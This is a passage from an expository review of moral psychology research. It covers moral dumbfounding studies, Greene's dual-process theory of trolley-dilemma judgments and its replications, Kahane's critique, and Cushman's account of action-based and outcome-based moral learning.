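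They therefore proposed a stricter rule, under which researchers should credit a participant with a reason only if the participant also states it before anyone suggests it. If the reason is a general principle about harm, the participant should also apply it to other cases. They tested this by asking about boxing, contact sports, and any activity in which two people might come to harm.

Their participants read about Julie and Mark online, gave a verdict, and typed their reasons. The researchers then showed them some counterarguments, stated that the act had harmed nobody, and asked how it could be wrong. Participants could answer that nothing was wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounding. The survey also included the 2015 questions about harm and norms, so the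 researchers could apply both the old rule and the new one to the same people.

The largest of their three studies had 502 participants. Each rule excludes participants who meet its standard for having a reason. The table shows how many participants remain under each rule and how many of those chose the dumbfounded answer.

| Whom the rule removes | People left | Dumbfounded | Share of those left | Share of all 502 |
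|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Anyone who endorses a harm or norm reason | 84 | 9 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Only those who both state and endorse it | 294 | 52 | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| The same, but those with a harm reason must also apply it consistently | 345 | 69 | 20.0% | 13.7% |

A woman might write in the box only that the story made her feel sick, choose the dumbfounded answer, and later say she cannot believe that the siblings' relationship would be unaffected. The 2015 rule would exclude her because she endorses a reason to do with harm. If the rule also required her to have stated that reason, she would count as dumbfounded. If she had instead written that the affair would ruin their relationship, either rule would exclude her, but the consistency test would include her again if she had no objection to boxing.

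The choice of denominator affects the rate almost as much. Under the 2015 rule, the rate is 10.7% of the people the rule leaves in, or 1.8% of the whole sample. The original figure of 1.9% was also a share of everyone surveyed. Before the final interviews, 4 students in that survey would have counted as dumbfounded, which is 7.5% of the 53 surveyed and 29% of the 14 without supporting reasons. Counting bare declarations would add 50 people to the 88 in the first row and raise the rate to 27%.

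Neither rule is a very good guide to what moved people. Of the 125 participants who saw nothing wrong with the act, 66 had endorsed a harm or norm reason, so endorsing one does not always lead to condemnation. Requiring people to state the reason as well removed only 7 of the 125, which McHugh and colleagues regard as the best evidence that their rule is more accurate. But some of this improvement is to be expected, because people who approve of an act are unlikely to write an objection when explaining their verdict. Someone can also doubt that the relationship will survive and still think adults are free to take the risk.

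The consistency test is too strict. In a smaller study of 111 people, only one stated the harm principle, endorsed it and applied it throughout. Few people condemn every activity that might hurt somebody, and a person who accepts boxing can still reasonably think that siblings should not risk their relationship. The researchers acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

Their online participants had no experimenter in the room, so embarrassment in front of one cannot explain the dumbfounded answers. Participants may still have thought that objections about harm were off limits, though, because they had read that the act harmed nobody.

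### Judging the risk

Most people think a drunk driver did wrong even if he gets home safely and harms nobody. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people judge the siblings Julie and Mark in the same way, because the two could not have known that everything would turn out well. A participant can therefore believe the whole story and still have a reason to condemn them, and the reminder that no harm occurred does not answer that reason.

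The team first asked 238 people how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences, and how wrong it was. They made Julie and Mark first cousins so that fewer people would give the harshest rating. The two answers correlated at 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the woman who ate human flesh. In two further experiments, using six stories in total, perceived risk again correlated with condemnation. Disgust did too, and in five of the six stories its correlation was stronger than that of perceived risk. These correlations cannot show whether people condemn an act because it seems risky or call it risky because they condemn it.

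A final experiment with 636 people tested this. Some read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as a failure of birth control. Others read about three irrelevant ways the story could have gone differently, such as taking place in Switzerland. On a seven-point scale, thinking about the possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibal. So thinking about possible harms affects verdicts, but only a little, and in the direction people were already leaning. People who came to think the act was safe might still condemn it just as much.

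### Other stories and other countries

The rate of dumbfounding also depends on the story. According to Stanley and colleagues, a 2001 study by Haidt and Matthew Hersh used eight stories about taboo acts and found rates from 7% to 60%, depending on the story and participants' politics. The slides in *Moral Dumbfounding* similarly criticize the 2015 experiments for leaving out the comparison with the Heinz dilemma. An absolute rate is hard to interpret when it varies so much with the method. It would be more informative to find that the same people are dumbfounded more often by the incest story than by the Heinz dilemma.

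In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made such comparisons in non-Western samples, again counting people as dumbfounded only if they chose the answer saying they could not think of a reason. Among 181 Indian participants, 26% were dumbfounded by Footbridge, 24% by the cannibalism story, 18% by Julie and Mark, and 11% by Heinz. Among 42 Chinese students, the cannibalism story dumbfounded the most people (31%), and Heinz dumbfounded slightly more (19%) than Julie and Mark did (17%). In a third sample of 253 people, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, Footbridge dumbfounded the most (19%). The participants were mainly students and graduates, so they may not represent their countries well.

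The Footbridge result is the most interesting of these because the story involves a man's death rather than a harmless taboo. Anyone who condemns pushing him could say that it kills an innocent person. The quarter of Indian participants who were dumbfounded had probably thought of this reason, read the counterargument that five others would live, and not known how to answer it. If so, some people who say they cannot think of a reason mean that they cannot think of one the experimenter has not already rebutted.

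McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding differently, treating moral judgment as a kind of categorization. In their account, people learn to class some acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them as wrong, as they learn other categories. Hardly anyone discusses incest, so people may never connect its wrongness with any reasons. The theory predicts dumbfounding over many kinds of act and in many populations, which fits these results, but several other theories would predict the same.

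### Unable to state a reason, or without one?

It is fairly clear that some people cannot state a reason for their verdict when asked. In the study of 502 people, 377 called the act wrong on the final page, and 88 of these, or 23%, said they could not think of a reason why. They may still have one. Stanley and colleagues point out that people find it hard to put considerations about risk into words, and may never have had to defend their views on incest. Pizarro and Bloom's argument about earlier reasoning also applies, since someone may have thought a question through years ago and remember only the answer.

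A low rate of dumbfounding would not show that reasons produce most verdicts, either. People who can state a reason may have found it after reaching their verdict, and McHugh and colleagues suspect that dumbfounding is uncommon because people are so good at this. Kurt Gray and colleagues have found that people quickly see harm in acts they consider wrong, even when a story is meant to have no victim. Royzman and colleagues accept that their students' belief in harm may have come from the verdict, but reply that the students sincerely held it and so had a reason. That shows that the students were not dumbfounded, though they may still have been rationalizing.

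Haidt's broader case against reasoning depends on a stronger claim, that people would keep their verdict even if they gave up their reasons. Few people change their minds in the interviews, and even in the online study, only 27 of the 379 people who began by condemning the act moved to a neutral or favorable view. This seems to show that the claim is right, but the arguments they faced assumed that the act was harmless. Someone who does not believe that has no reason to change her verdict, so keeping it does not show that she is unresponsive to reasons.

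Comparing people who had different beliefs is more revealing. Of the 84 online participants who endorsed neither a harm reason nor a norm reason, 59 (70%) saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, compared with 16% of the other 418. The split was nearly the same in the 2015 survey, where 10 of the 14 students without supporting reasons thought the act was OK, compared with 7 of the other 39. People without an objection to the act mostly do not condemn it, as a rationalist would expect. Some participants may have adjusted their beliefs about harm to suit their verdict, since both surveys asked for the verdict first. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to persuade people that the act was safe and then see whether they still condemned it. The devil's advocate was supposed to do this, but none of the students who condemned the act in the 2015 interviews were persuaded.

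## Dual-process theory: when deliberation overrides intuition

Joshua Greene agrees with Haidt that feelings drive many moral verdicts, but he thinks reasoning can produce its own verdicts, which sometimes override the emotional ones. He developed his dual-process theory to explain why people who accept the sacrifice in Switch often reject it in Footbridge. In its original form, the theory also predicts that more people will be willing to push the man if they have more time and attention to reflect.

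### The original sequence

According to the original theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death quickly triggers an aversive feeling, which favors the verdict that pushing is wrong. A slower, more effortful process compares the outcomes and favors pushing, since five deaths are worse than one. To accept the sacrifice, a person has to override the feeling, which takes further effort, and many people never do. Switch is easier because pulling a lever arouses little aversion.

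The theory claims both that automatic processes generate deontological verdicts and that controlled, conscious processes generate utilitarian ones. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) points out that either claim could be true without the other, and that much of the evidence cited for the theory supports only the first. Haidt could accept the first claim, but he and Greene disagree about the second.

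In 2001, Greene and colleagues published their first evidence, from brain scans of people judging moral and nonmoral dilemmas. Some were "personal" dilemmas like Footbridge, in which the agent seriously injures a particular person and does more than deflect an existing threat. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas like Switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several areas researchers then associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with working memory. In the second of two experiments, people who approved of the harm in a personal dilemma took much longer to answer. The team attributed the delay to interference from emotion.

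These scans compared one kind of dilemma with another, so they cannot show that different processes produce the two answers to the same dilemma, as Quinlan and Cohen point out in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025). Greene's team compared the two answers in 2004. In difficult personal dilemmas, accepting the harm went with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area toward the front and side of the brain that the team linked to abstract reasoning and self-control. But this area is active in many kinds of tasks, so its activity is weak evidence of any particular kind of thinking. When McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the timing data in 2009, they found that the predicted pattern disappeared once they removed a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the harm.

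A more direct test is to interfere with people's reasoning. In 2008, Greene and colleagues gave 82 students personal dilemmas on which people tend to disagree, while digits scrolled across the screen below the text. In one condition, the students also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If utilitarian answers require effort, this extra task should make them slower or rarer. The task slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, as the theory predicts. However, the students gave utilitarian answers just as often with the task as without it. Florian Cova and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 85 people, and Greene now lists their results among the evidence that utilitarian answers are not slower.

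### Which answer comes first?

Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, asked people to answer each dilemma twice. In one dilemma, water is flooding a submarine and will kill 12 people on the upper level unless the participant diverts it to the lower level, where it will kill four, including the participant's brother. People first gave whatever response came to mind, against a deadline and while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left little time or attention for reasoning. They then answered again without either constraint. If the original theory is right, most people who accept the sacrifice in their second answer should have rejected it in their first.

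Most of the utilitarian answers people gave after deliberating had been utilitarian from the start. In Bago and De Neys's first study, about 74% of the pairs of answers were utilitarian both times and about 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian, so 87.5% of the final utilitarian answers matched the first ones. To check whether people were repeating their first answer to look consistent, Bago and De Neys asked another group for only one answer. In that group, 85.4% of the answers were utilitarian, almost the same as the 84.5% of final answers in the main study.

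The figure of 87.5% partly reflects how popular the sacrifice was in these dilemmas. About 10% of the pairs of answers were deontological both times, and 4 or 5% changed from utilitarian to deontological. So about half of the answers that began as deontological became utilitarian, while only about 6% of those that began as utilitarian went the other way. Deliberation shifted answers toward the greater good in this study, though it produced few of the utilitarian answers. In a second study, with dilemmas in which few people accepted the sacrifice, changes of mind were again rare. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture slides, calculates that across all the studies about 84% of the final deontological answers had also been deontological at first, within half a percentage point of the equivalent share for utilitarian answers.

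People who reject the sacrifice also seem to recognize, without deliberating, that it would save more lives. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, gave people ordinary dilemmas, in which they could kill one person to save five, and reversed ones, in which they could kill five to save one. The reversed version creates no moral conflict because nobody has a moral reason to act. People who rejected the sacrifice in the ordinary version were less confident in their answer than people were in the reversed version, which suggests that they saw a reason to save the five. This difference remained when people had to memorize a complicated pattern of dots, a task that makes deliberation harder and should have removed the difference if they needed to deliberate to see the case for the sacrifice.

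Response times are hard to interpret because people are generally slower to give an answer that is unusual for them. If most people reject pushing the man, those who accept it may be slow for that reason alone. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay therefore estimated how inclined each person was to accept sacrifices and how strongly each dilemma discouraged it. They then compared response times at the point where a person is equally likely to give either answer. If people reach utilitarian answers by correcting a first impulse, those answers should still take longer at that point. In a meta-analysis of 26 data sets, they found no difference.

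*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies, with 14,003 participants in total, that tried to encourage or hinder reflection. Some gave people a second task to do at the same time, and others tired or stressed them beforehand, told them to think carefully or go with their gut, or controlled how long they had. On average, more reflection raised utilitarian judgment by 0.06 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Small studies with unwelcome results seem to be missing from the published literature. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to -0.02 by one method and -0.11 by another, though the second tends to overcorrect. The effect was no larger in personal dilemmas, where Greene's theory most clearly predicts an effect. Studies that confirmed their manipulation worked showed a still tiny average effect of 0.11.

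One of the larger experiments in that analysis, with about 1,100 participants, suggests that the effect of time pressure may be small. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that people gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time under time pressure and 45.3% of the time when they had to wait before answering. The theory predicts a difference in the opposite direction, with more utilitarian answers after a wait.

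*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes several experiments in which a memory task made people less willing to accept sacrifices. But the task may have made people more inclined to do nothing, rather than changing how they weighed outcomes. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues write each dilemma in four versions, in which a moral norm either forbids the action or calls for it, and acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good. They use a person's answers to all four versions to estimate the person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and general preference for doing nothing. In 2017, they found that memorizing a string of characters increased the preference for doing nothing and left sensitivity to consequences unchanged. In an ordinary experiment, the same change would have looked like a failure of utilitarian reasoning, because doing nothing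 in Footbridge counts as the deontological answer.

### Greene's revision and the brain-damaged patients

In a 2023 reply to De Neys, Greene accepted that neither kind of answer is reliably faster. He stopped describing the two processes as fast and slow but still held that there are two. He now thinks that both responses come to mind quickly and that people need further processing to decide between them. One response is a feeling that the act is wrong. It depends on whether the agent pushes the man or hits a switch, a detail that influences people without their knowing it and that they would find hard to defend as morally important. The other comes from explicitly understanding the costs and benefits, although comparing five lives with one may take little deliberation. Fiery Cushman has reframed the distinction as between values attached to actions and values attached to outcomes, and Greene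 has adopted this version.

Greene's main evidence for two processes comes from people with brain damage. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the same area as in Damasio's patients. These six patients accepted sacrifices like the one in Footbridge far more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere. Measurements of their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, also showed impaired emotional responses. Three other teams have since reported similar results.

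Damage to other brain areas seems to have the opposite effect. In 2016, Cornelia McCormick and colleagues found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, were far more likely to give deontological answers. Both skin conductance and the patients' own reports suggested that strong emotions were responsible. Mieke Verfaellie and colleagues reported similar results in 2021. In 2022, Jack van Honk and colleagues found more deontological judgment in people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, which helps people choose actions for the sake of their results. Greene also cites a contrary study from 2016, in which Carl Craver and colleagues found no such shift in their patients with hippocampal damage.

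These results are more dramatic than anything from the reaction-time experiments, but they come from small groups of unusual people. Damage to different parts of the brain had opposite effects, as we would expect if two processes compete. But this might also happen if a single process weighs several considerations and the damage removes one of them.

The patients' answers are good evidence that emotion supports the deontological response, but they fit poorly with the second half of Greene's theory, that reasoning produces the utilitarian one. Kahane notes that people with ventromedial damage reach utilitarian answers faster than healthy people do. In many of them, the damage extends to the part of the dorsolateral cortex that was active in the 2004 study when healthy people accepted a sacrifice. If these patients can reach the utilitarian answer quickly and without that area, its activity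 in healthy people probably does not reflect a comparison of harms and benefits.

Greene's other main reason for calling the utilitarian response more rational is that people who accept utilitarian sacrifices also tend to make more rational judgments outside morality (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020, *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*). But a lasting difference between people does not show what would happen if any one of them thought for longer. The revised theory no longer gives a clear answer to that question, because if both responses are present from the start, extra time could help either of them.

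### Kahane's objection: content or process?

Kahane thinks that researchers confused the content of an answer with the process behind it. In Footbridge, the utilitarian answer is counterintuitive and the deontological one is intuitive. A difference between people who give these answers might therefore come from going against intuition rather than from utilitarianism. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. One example is Kant's claim that one must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that one should lie, so in this case the deontological answer is counterintuitive.

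Kahane and colleagues tested this by scanning 16 people. *Cold or calculating?* describes the design, which used eight dilemmas with an intuitive deontological answer and ten with an intuitive utilitarian one. The team counted an answer as intuitive if at least two-thirds of 18 other people had given it without reflecting. Brain activity during counterintuitive answers was similar whether people accepted a sacrifice or refused to lie to prevent harm. This supports Kahane's reading, though an experiment with 16 people could easily have missed real differences. Counterintuitive answers also took no longer than intuitive ones and did not involve more dorsolateral activity. Kahane concedes that this gives only qualified support to the idea that going against intuition takes controlled thought.

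Kahane's other argument does not depend on scans. If accepting the sacrifice in Footbridge takes effort, the effort cannot be for counting, because everyone can see that five is more than one, including those who refuse to push. He suggests that people are weighing a duty to save lives against a duty not to harm an innocent person, and that some decide the first is weightier in this case. This is a deontological way of thinking, because a strict utilitarian recognizes only one duty, to bring about the best outcome, and so has no competing duty to weigh.

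Kahane finds support for this in the answers people give when researchers offer them more options than yes or no. Most of those who would allow the man's death call it permissible but not required, whereas a utilitarian should think it required. People who choose the sacrifice also tend to report guilt, which would be odd if they regarded their aversion as a mere reflex to suppress. The brain-damaged patients, who seem to find the choice easy, may resemble utilitarians most in this respect. If Kahane is right, we can learn little about utilitarian thinking from the effort people make in these experiments, and Greene cannot base his argument for utilitarianism on it.

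The standard dilemmas also may not always pose the intended choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one. Quinlan and Cohen describe an exercise in which five professional philosophers examined a set adapted from Greene's and judged that only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones offered that choice.

### Prompting people to reflect

In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported the best-known attempt to prompt reflection. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Solving such puzzles might put people in the habit of questioning a first impression. In the first experiment, some participants took the test before judging three dilemmas and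 others took it afterward. One dilemma was Footbridge. In the other two, a submarine captain can save the crew's oxygen by shooting a dying man, and a mother can save a group in hiding by smothering her crying baby. Participants who took the test first found the killings more acceptable, and the more puzzles they had solved, the more acceptable they found them.

Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, repeated the experiment and reviewed earlier attempts. Paxton, Bruni and Greene reproduced the effect in 2014, but with a different dilemma and only 17 people. Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019) failed to reproduce it. Pereira used new puzzles because many participants in online studies already know the old ones, and found a small difference in the opposite direction. The table gives the average acceptability of the killings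 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Paxton, Bruni and Greene, 2014 | 17 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira, 2024 | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

The average difference across the last three experiments, weighted by size, is about 0.02 points, so the original effect was probably a fluke or much smaller than it seemed. Pereira did find that among people who took the puzzles first, those who solved more were more accepting of the killings. But this correlation was not reliably stronger than the one among people who took the puzzles last, so it may only show that reflective people judge such cases differently from others.

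The second experiment in the 2012 paper used the story of Julie and Mark from the dumbfounding interviews. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and some had extra time to think before answering. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among those with extra time. This fits the rationalist view, since it suggests that reflection made people sensitive to the quality of an argument. But the evidence is thin because it depends on an interaction between two factors in one experiment.

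François Jaquet and Florian Cova tested whether Greene's theory holds for other moral questions on which utilitarians and deontologists disagree. They asked people about harmless violations, the difference between acts and omissions, how much we owe to those in need, and what justifies punishment. Participants in the first study also had to do another task, and those in the second had little time. In the other three studies, the researchers encouraged reflection with puzzles or instructions. The results strongly supported the theory for harmless violations, where more reflection went with less condemnation, and partly supported it for duties to help others. Jaquet and Cova do not claim similar support for the theory on acts and omissions or on punishment.

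Asking people to think about reasons can also strengthen the deontological side. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on their intuitions. The team used 48 dilemmas and the method that separates norms, consequences and a preference for doing nothing. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, participants who had to think about their intuitions showed no similar increase in sensitivity to norms. The time people spent on their answers did not explain the effect either, so the content of their thinking seems to have mattered more than its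 duration.

Quinlan and Cohen object to the method behind these figures, which assumes that anyone who responds to a norm or a consequence always gives the matching answer. If someone tries to follow a norm but makes a mistake, the method counts them as not having responded to it. Careful thought might therefore raise the score for norms just by reducing mistakes, though it is not obvious why the score for consequences would then stay mostly unchanged. The researchers also did not control which reasons people considered, and "do not kill" may come to mind more easily than a calculation of lives when somebody asks for a reason.

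### Does reflection favor one side?

There is no good evidence that deliberation overrides intuition in trolley cases. Rehren's average effect is close to zero, and individual studies have found effects in both directions. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) asked 119 female Japanese students for an intuitive answer, a deliberate one, and another after a group discussion. The share of utilitarian answers was 52.9% at first, 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after discussion. An average near zero doesn't show that reflection leaves people's verdicts unchanged, because larger individual changes could cancel out, as some did in Bago and De Neys's experiments.

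The correlation between a reflective style and utilitarian answers may arise because reflective people are more lenient, and so more willing to let others act in ways they would not themselves advise. Gouiran and Cova suggest this explanation, pointing out that the correlation holds when researchers ask whether the sacrifice is permissible, but disappears when they ask whether it is recommended. Their explanation fits Kahane's observation that people who accept the sacrifice rarely think it required, and Jaquet and Cova's finding that reflection reduces condemnation of harmless acts. But leniency does not explain why thinking about reasons made Ng's participants more attentive to norms, including norms against causing harm.

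A simpler possibility is that reflection moves people toward whichever side has reasons they had not yet considered. In Footbridge, there are strong reasons for either answer, and most people feel the force of both from the start. But someone who condemns a harmless act and then looks for a reason may not find one. This would explain why reflection has a clearer effect on harmless violations than on trolley cases. It also roughly fits the dumbfounding surveys, where most people who had no objection to Julie and Mark's behavior did not condemn it.

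## Values learned for actions and values computed from outcomes

Bago and De Neys's experiments suggest that people feel the pull of both answers in Footbridge from the start. Cushman (2013) proposed that this conflict is between two ways of learning what is good or bad, which researchers had first described in machine learning and then found evidence for in the brain. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) made a similar proposal. The older contrast between emotion and reasoning does not explain the conflict well. As Cushman points out, knowing that five is more than one moves nobody to act unless they also care about the five. And a feeling can distinguish pushing a man from hitting a switch only if the mind has first processed the details of the act.

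### Two ways of valuing an action

Model-free learning attaches a value directly to an action. Each time someone performs the action, its value moves part of the way toward the result:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here a is the action, Q(a) is the value stored for it, and r is the reward that followed, which is negative if the outcome was bad. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The learning rate α is the fraction of that error, between 0 and 1, that the learner corrects each time. The arrow means that the value computed on the right replaces the old one. In Cushman's example, an action with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the value rises to 1.5, so α is about 0.29.

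The stored value ends up near the average of recent results, but the learner keeps no record of the individual results. Fuller versions of the rule store a separate value for each situation, since hitting a nail with a hammer is different from hitting a shin. They also let a first step gain value from a reward that comes several steps later.

Model-based evaluation starts from beliefs about what causes what, and computes an action's value from its expected outcomes:

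V(a) = Σ P(o|a)U(o)

V(a) is the value of action a, o is a possible outcome, P(o|a) is the probability of o if one performs a, and U(o) is how good or bad o would be. Σ means adding up the products for all possible outcomes. This method adjusts immediately to new information, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many possible outcomes.

An experiment with rats distinguishes values learned for actions from values computed from outcomes. Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat until they lost interest in it. A rat that computed the value of pressing from its outcome would stop, because it now valued the food less. Under some conditions the rats stopped, but under others they kept pressing, as if the pressing itself had become valuable. Cushman concludes that rats, like people, can learn in both ways.

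### How fast each value changes

Suppose Ruth grew up in a family where contradicting an older relative always brought a slap, and her stored value for doing so is −10. On her first day as a nurse, the senior doctors tell her they want nurses to challenge them, and she believes them. The probability of punishment in her causal model falls from 1 to 0, so the computed value of speaking up rises at once from −10 to 0. If she still thought there was a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the computed value would rise to −1.

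Her stored value changes only with experience. Suppose that nothing bad happens when she speaks up (r = 0) and that her learning rate is 0.1. After the first time, the value is −10 + 0.1[0 − (−10)] = −9. Each further trial multiplies the value by 0.9, so after n trials it is −10 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Times Ruth has spoken up | Stored value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −9 | 0 |
| 5 | −5.9 | 0 |
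| 10 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −1.2 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an insight can change a person's considered view while the aversion persists. Ruth can sincerely believe that nurses should challenge doctors and still dread doing it. The doctors' explanation has had an effect on her even if she still hesitates. But if the dread keeps her silent, she never gets the experience that would reduce it, and the stored value stays at −10.

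Crockett describes a way around this, using a class of algorithms called Dyna. The learner uses its causal model to generate imaginary trials and updates its stored values from those as well as from real ones. If people do something similar, Ruth could weaken her aversion by repeatedly picturing herself speaking up without any trouble. Cushman also cites evidence that people can acquire stored values by watching others or listening to advice, though the brain signals seem to be weaker when people watch than when they act. So reflection may be able to change an aversion, but probably more through rehearsal than through a single good argument.

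### Applying the theory to the trolley cases

In Footbridge, the computed value favors pushing, as long as the person cares about all six lives roughly equally. But people have learned to associate pushing with bad outcomes. Children who push others get scolded and see the victim cry, and a push in a film usually ends badly too. People haven't learned this about hitting a switch, so Switch produces much less conflict. Crockett adds a third influence, a reflex-like tendency to hold back from acting when people expect something awful. Crockett compares the three to experts who each vote for an action, so the choice depends on their combined weight.

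Past experience with pushing cannot explain every difference between the cases. In one variant, the bystander uses a switch to open a trapdoor under the man on the footbridge. People judge this worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track where it will kill a man, though neither involves pushing. Cushman suggests that people also store values for the goals they adopt while carrying out a plan. Adopting the goal of harming somebody has usually turned out badly, unlike adopting the goal of diverting a trolley.

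Crockett explains the same difference by people's tendency to abandon a line of thought when they reach something terrible. In the side-track case, the man's death and the rescue of the five are separate results of the same act, so a person who avoids thinking about the death can still count the rescue. In the trapdoor case, the rescue happens only because of the death, so a person who stops at the death never considers the rescue.

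Cushman's theory also suggests why people who condemned incest between Julie and Mark tended to look for harms. A stored value contains no record of the events that produced it, so people trying to justify it have to reason about outcomes. The aversion remains even if an interviewer rules those outcomes out. But Cushman concedes that the aversion to sibling incest is probably at least partly innate, so learning from rewards and punishments cannot fully explain it.

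### Aversion to harmless violence

If people attach values to actions themselves, they should dislike performing a violent action even when they know it will hurt nobody. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues) tested this with 108 volunteers. One group performed five pretend attacks. They hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third performed similar movements with no pretend victim, such as slicing a cardboard loaf.

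The researchers measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels constricted, which tends to happen under unpleasant stress. While volunteers waited for the first action, constriction rose by an average of 89.8 units among those about to perform an attack, 30.7 among those about to watch one, and 29.9 in the third group. If the volunteers had been reacting only to the thought of a victim's pain, those about to watch should have reacted as strongly as those about to attack.

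The other results are less clear. The team excluded 33 people from the physiological analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment, errors or implausible readings. Attackers and watchers reported equally bad moods afterward. Volunteers who reacted more strongly were less willing to accept sacrifices in moral dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). But this correlation was largest among the watchers, which is odd if what matters is an aversion to performing the act.

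The attackers may also have disliked being seen as someone who does such things. *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) describes a then unpublished experiment that weakens this explanation. Participants prepared to perform pretend attacks in either a typical way, such as pulling a trigger, or an unusual way, such as pulling it with a string. Their blood pressure rose more before the typical attacks, although the imagined harm was the same.

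Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, tested whether such aversions predict moral judgment. They asked people how much it would upset them to perform harmless actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and to witness painful outcomes, such as someone stepping on broken glass. People also judged how wrong it was to harm one person to save several. Among 330 people, both kinds of aversion predicted condemnation about equally well, with correlations of 0.35 for actions and 0.34 for outcomes. Aversion to actions was the better predictor among 93 people who had judged the dilemmas two or three years earlier (0.31 against 0.18), and when separate groups of 73 people rated the actions and the outcomes (0.49 against 0.15).

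Sacrificial dilemmas are a poor test of concern about outcomes, however, because somebody dies whatever one does. Miller and Cushman therefore also discuss a study of mercy killing, in which a dying person asks to be killed by one of 23 methods, from pills to a shotgun. One group rated how upsetting it would be to act out each method in a film, another how much suffering the method would cause, and a third how wrong it would be to kill the person that way. The first two ratings together explained about 70% of the variation in the third, and they were not significantly correlated with each other. That is a large share, but it describes differences between methods after averaging over people, and individual verdicts are probably much harder to predict.

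The evidence on the other half of the theory comes from Patil and colleagues, who studied 4,204 people in eight studies, using questionnaires, reasoning tasks and measurements of brain anatomy. They asked whether good reasoners accept sacrifices because they weigh costs and benefits or because harming people bothers them less. In several studies, they estimated the two tendencies separately. People who reasoned better or more habitually were more inclined to maximize welfare but no less averse to harm. We would expect this if the two responses have separate sources, though the evidence is correlational.

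None of these studies observed anyone acquiring a moral aversion. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues' *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020) came closer by studying how people learn which of their choices cause harm. People relied more on model-free learning when the harm would fall on someone else rather than themselves. How much they relied on it also varied with their moral judgments.

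### Ayars's objections

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argues that aversion to an act is not enough to make people judge it wrong. Sam, for example, has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. He may find cafés very unpleasant from then on, but he will not think it wrong to visit one. The volunteers who shot an experimenter with a replica gun presumably did not think they had done wrong either. Ayars suggests that people condemn an act only when they also recognize that it breaks a rule, and that aversion may then strengthen their judgment.

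This objection seems right, so a persistent aversion does not necessarily mean that a person's values are unchanged. If Ruth has given up the rule that one must not contradict one's elders, she has revised her values even though she still dreads contradicting them, and an experimenter who measured only her blood pressure would miss the change.

Ayars also doubts that people's histories differ in the way the theory requires. Children as young as three condemn pushing the man, and in one study about 90% of people did. Boys see and commit more violence than girls, so if the theory were right, Ayars would expect men to object more to pushing, but a survey of 8,778 people found men slightly more willing to accept such sacrifices.

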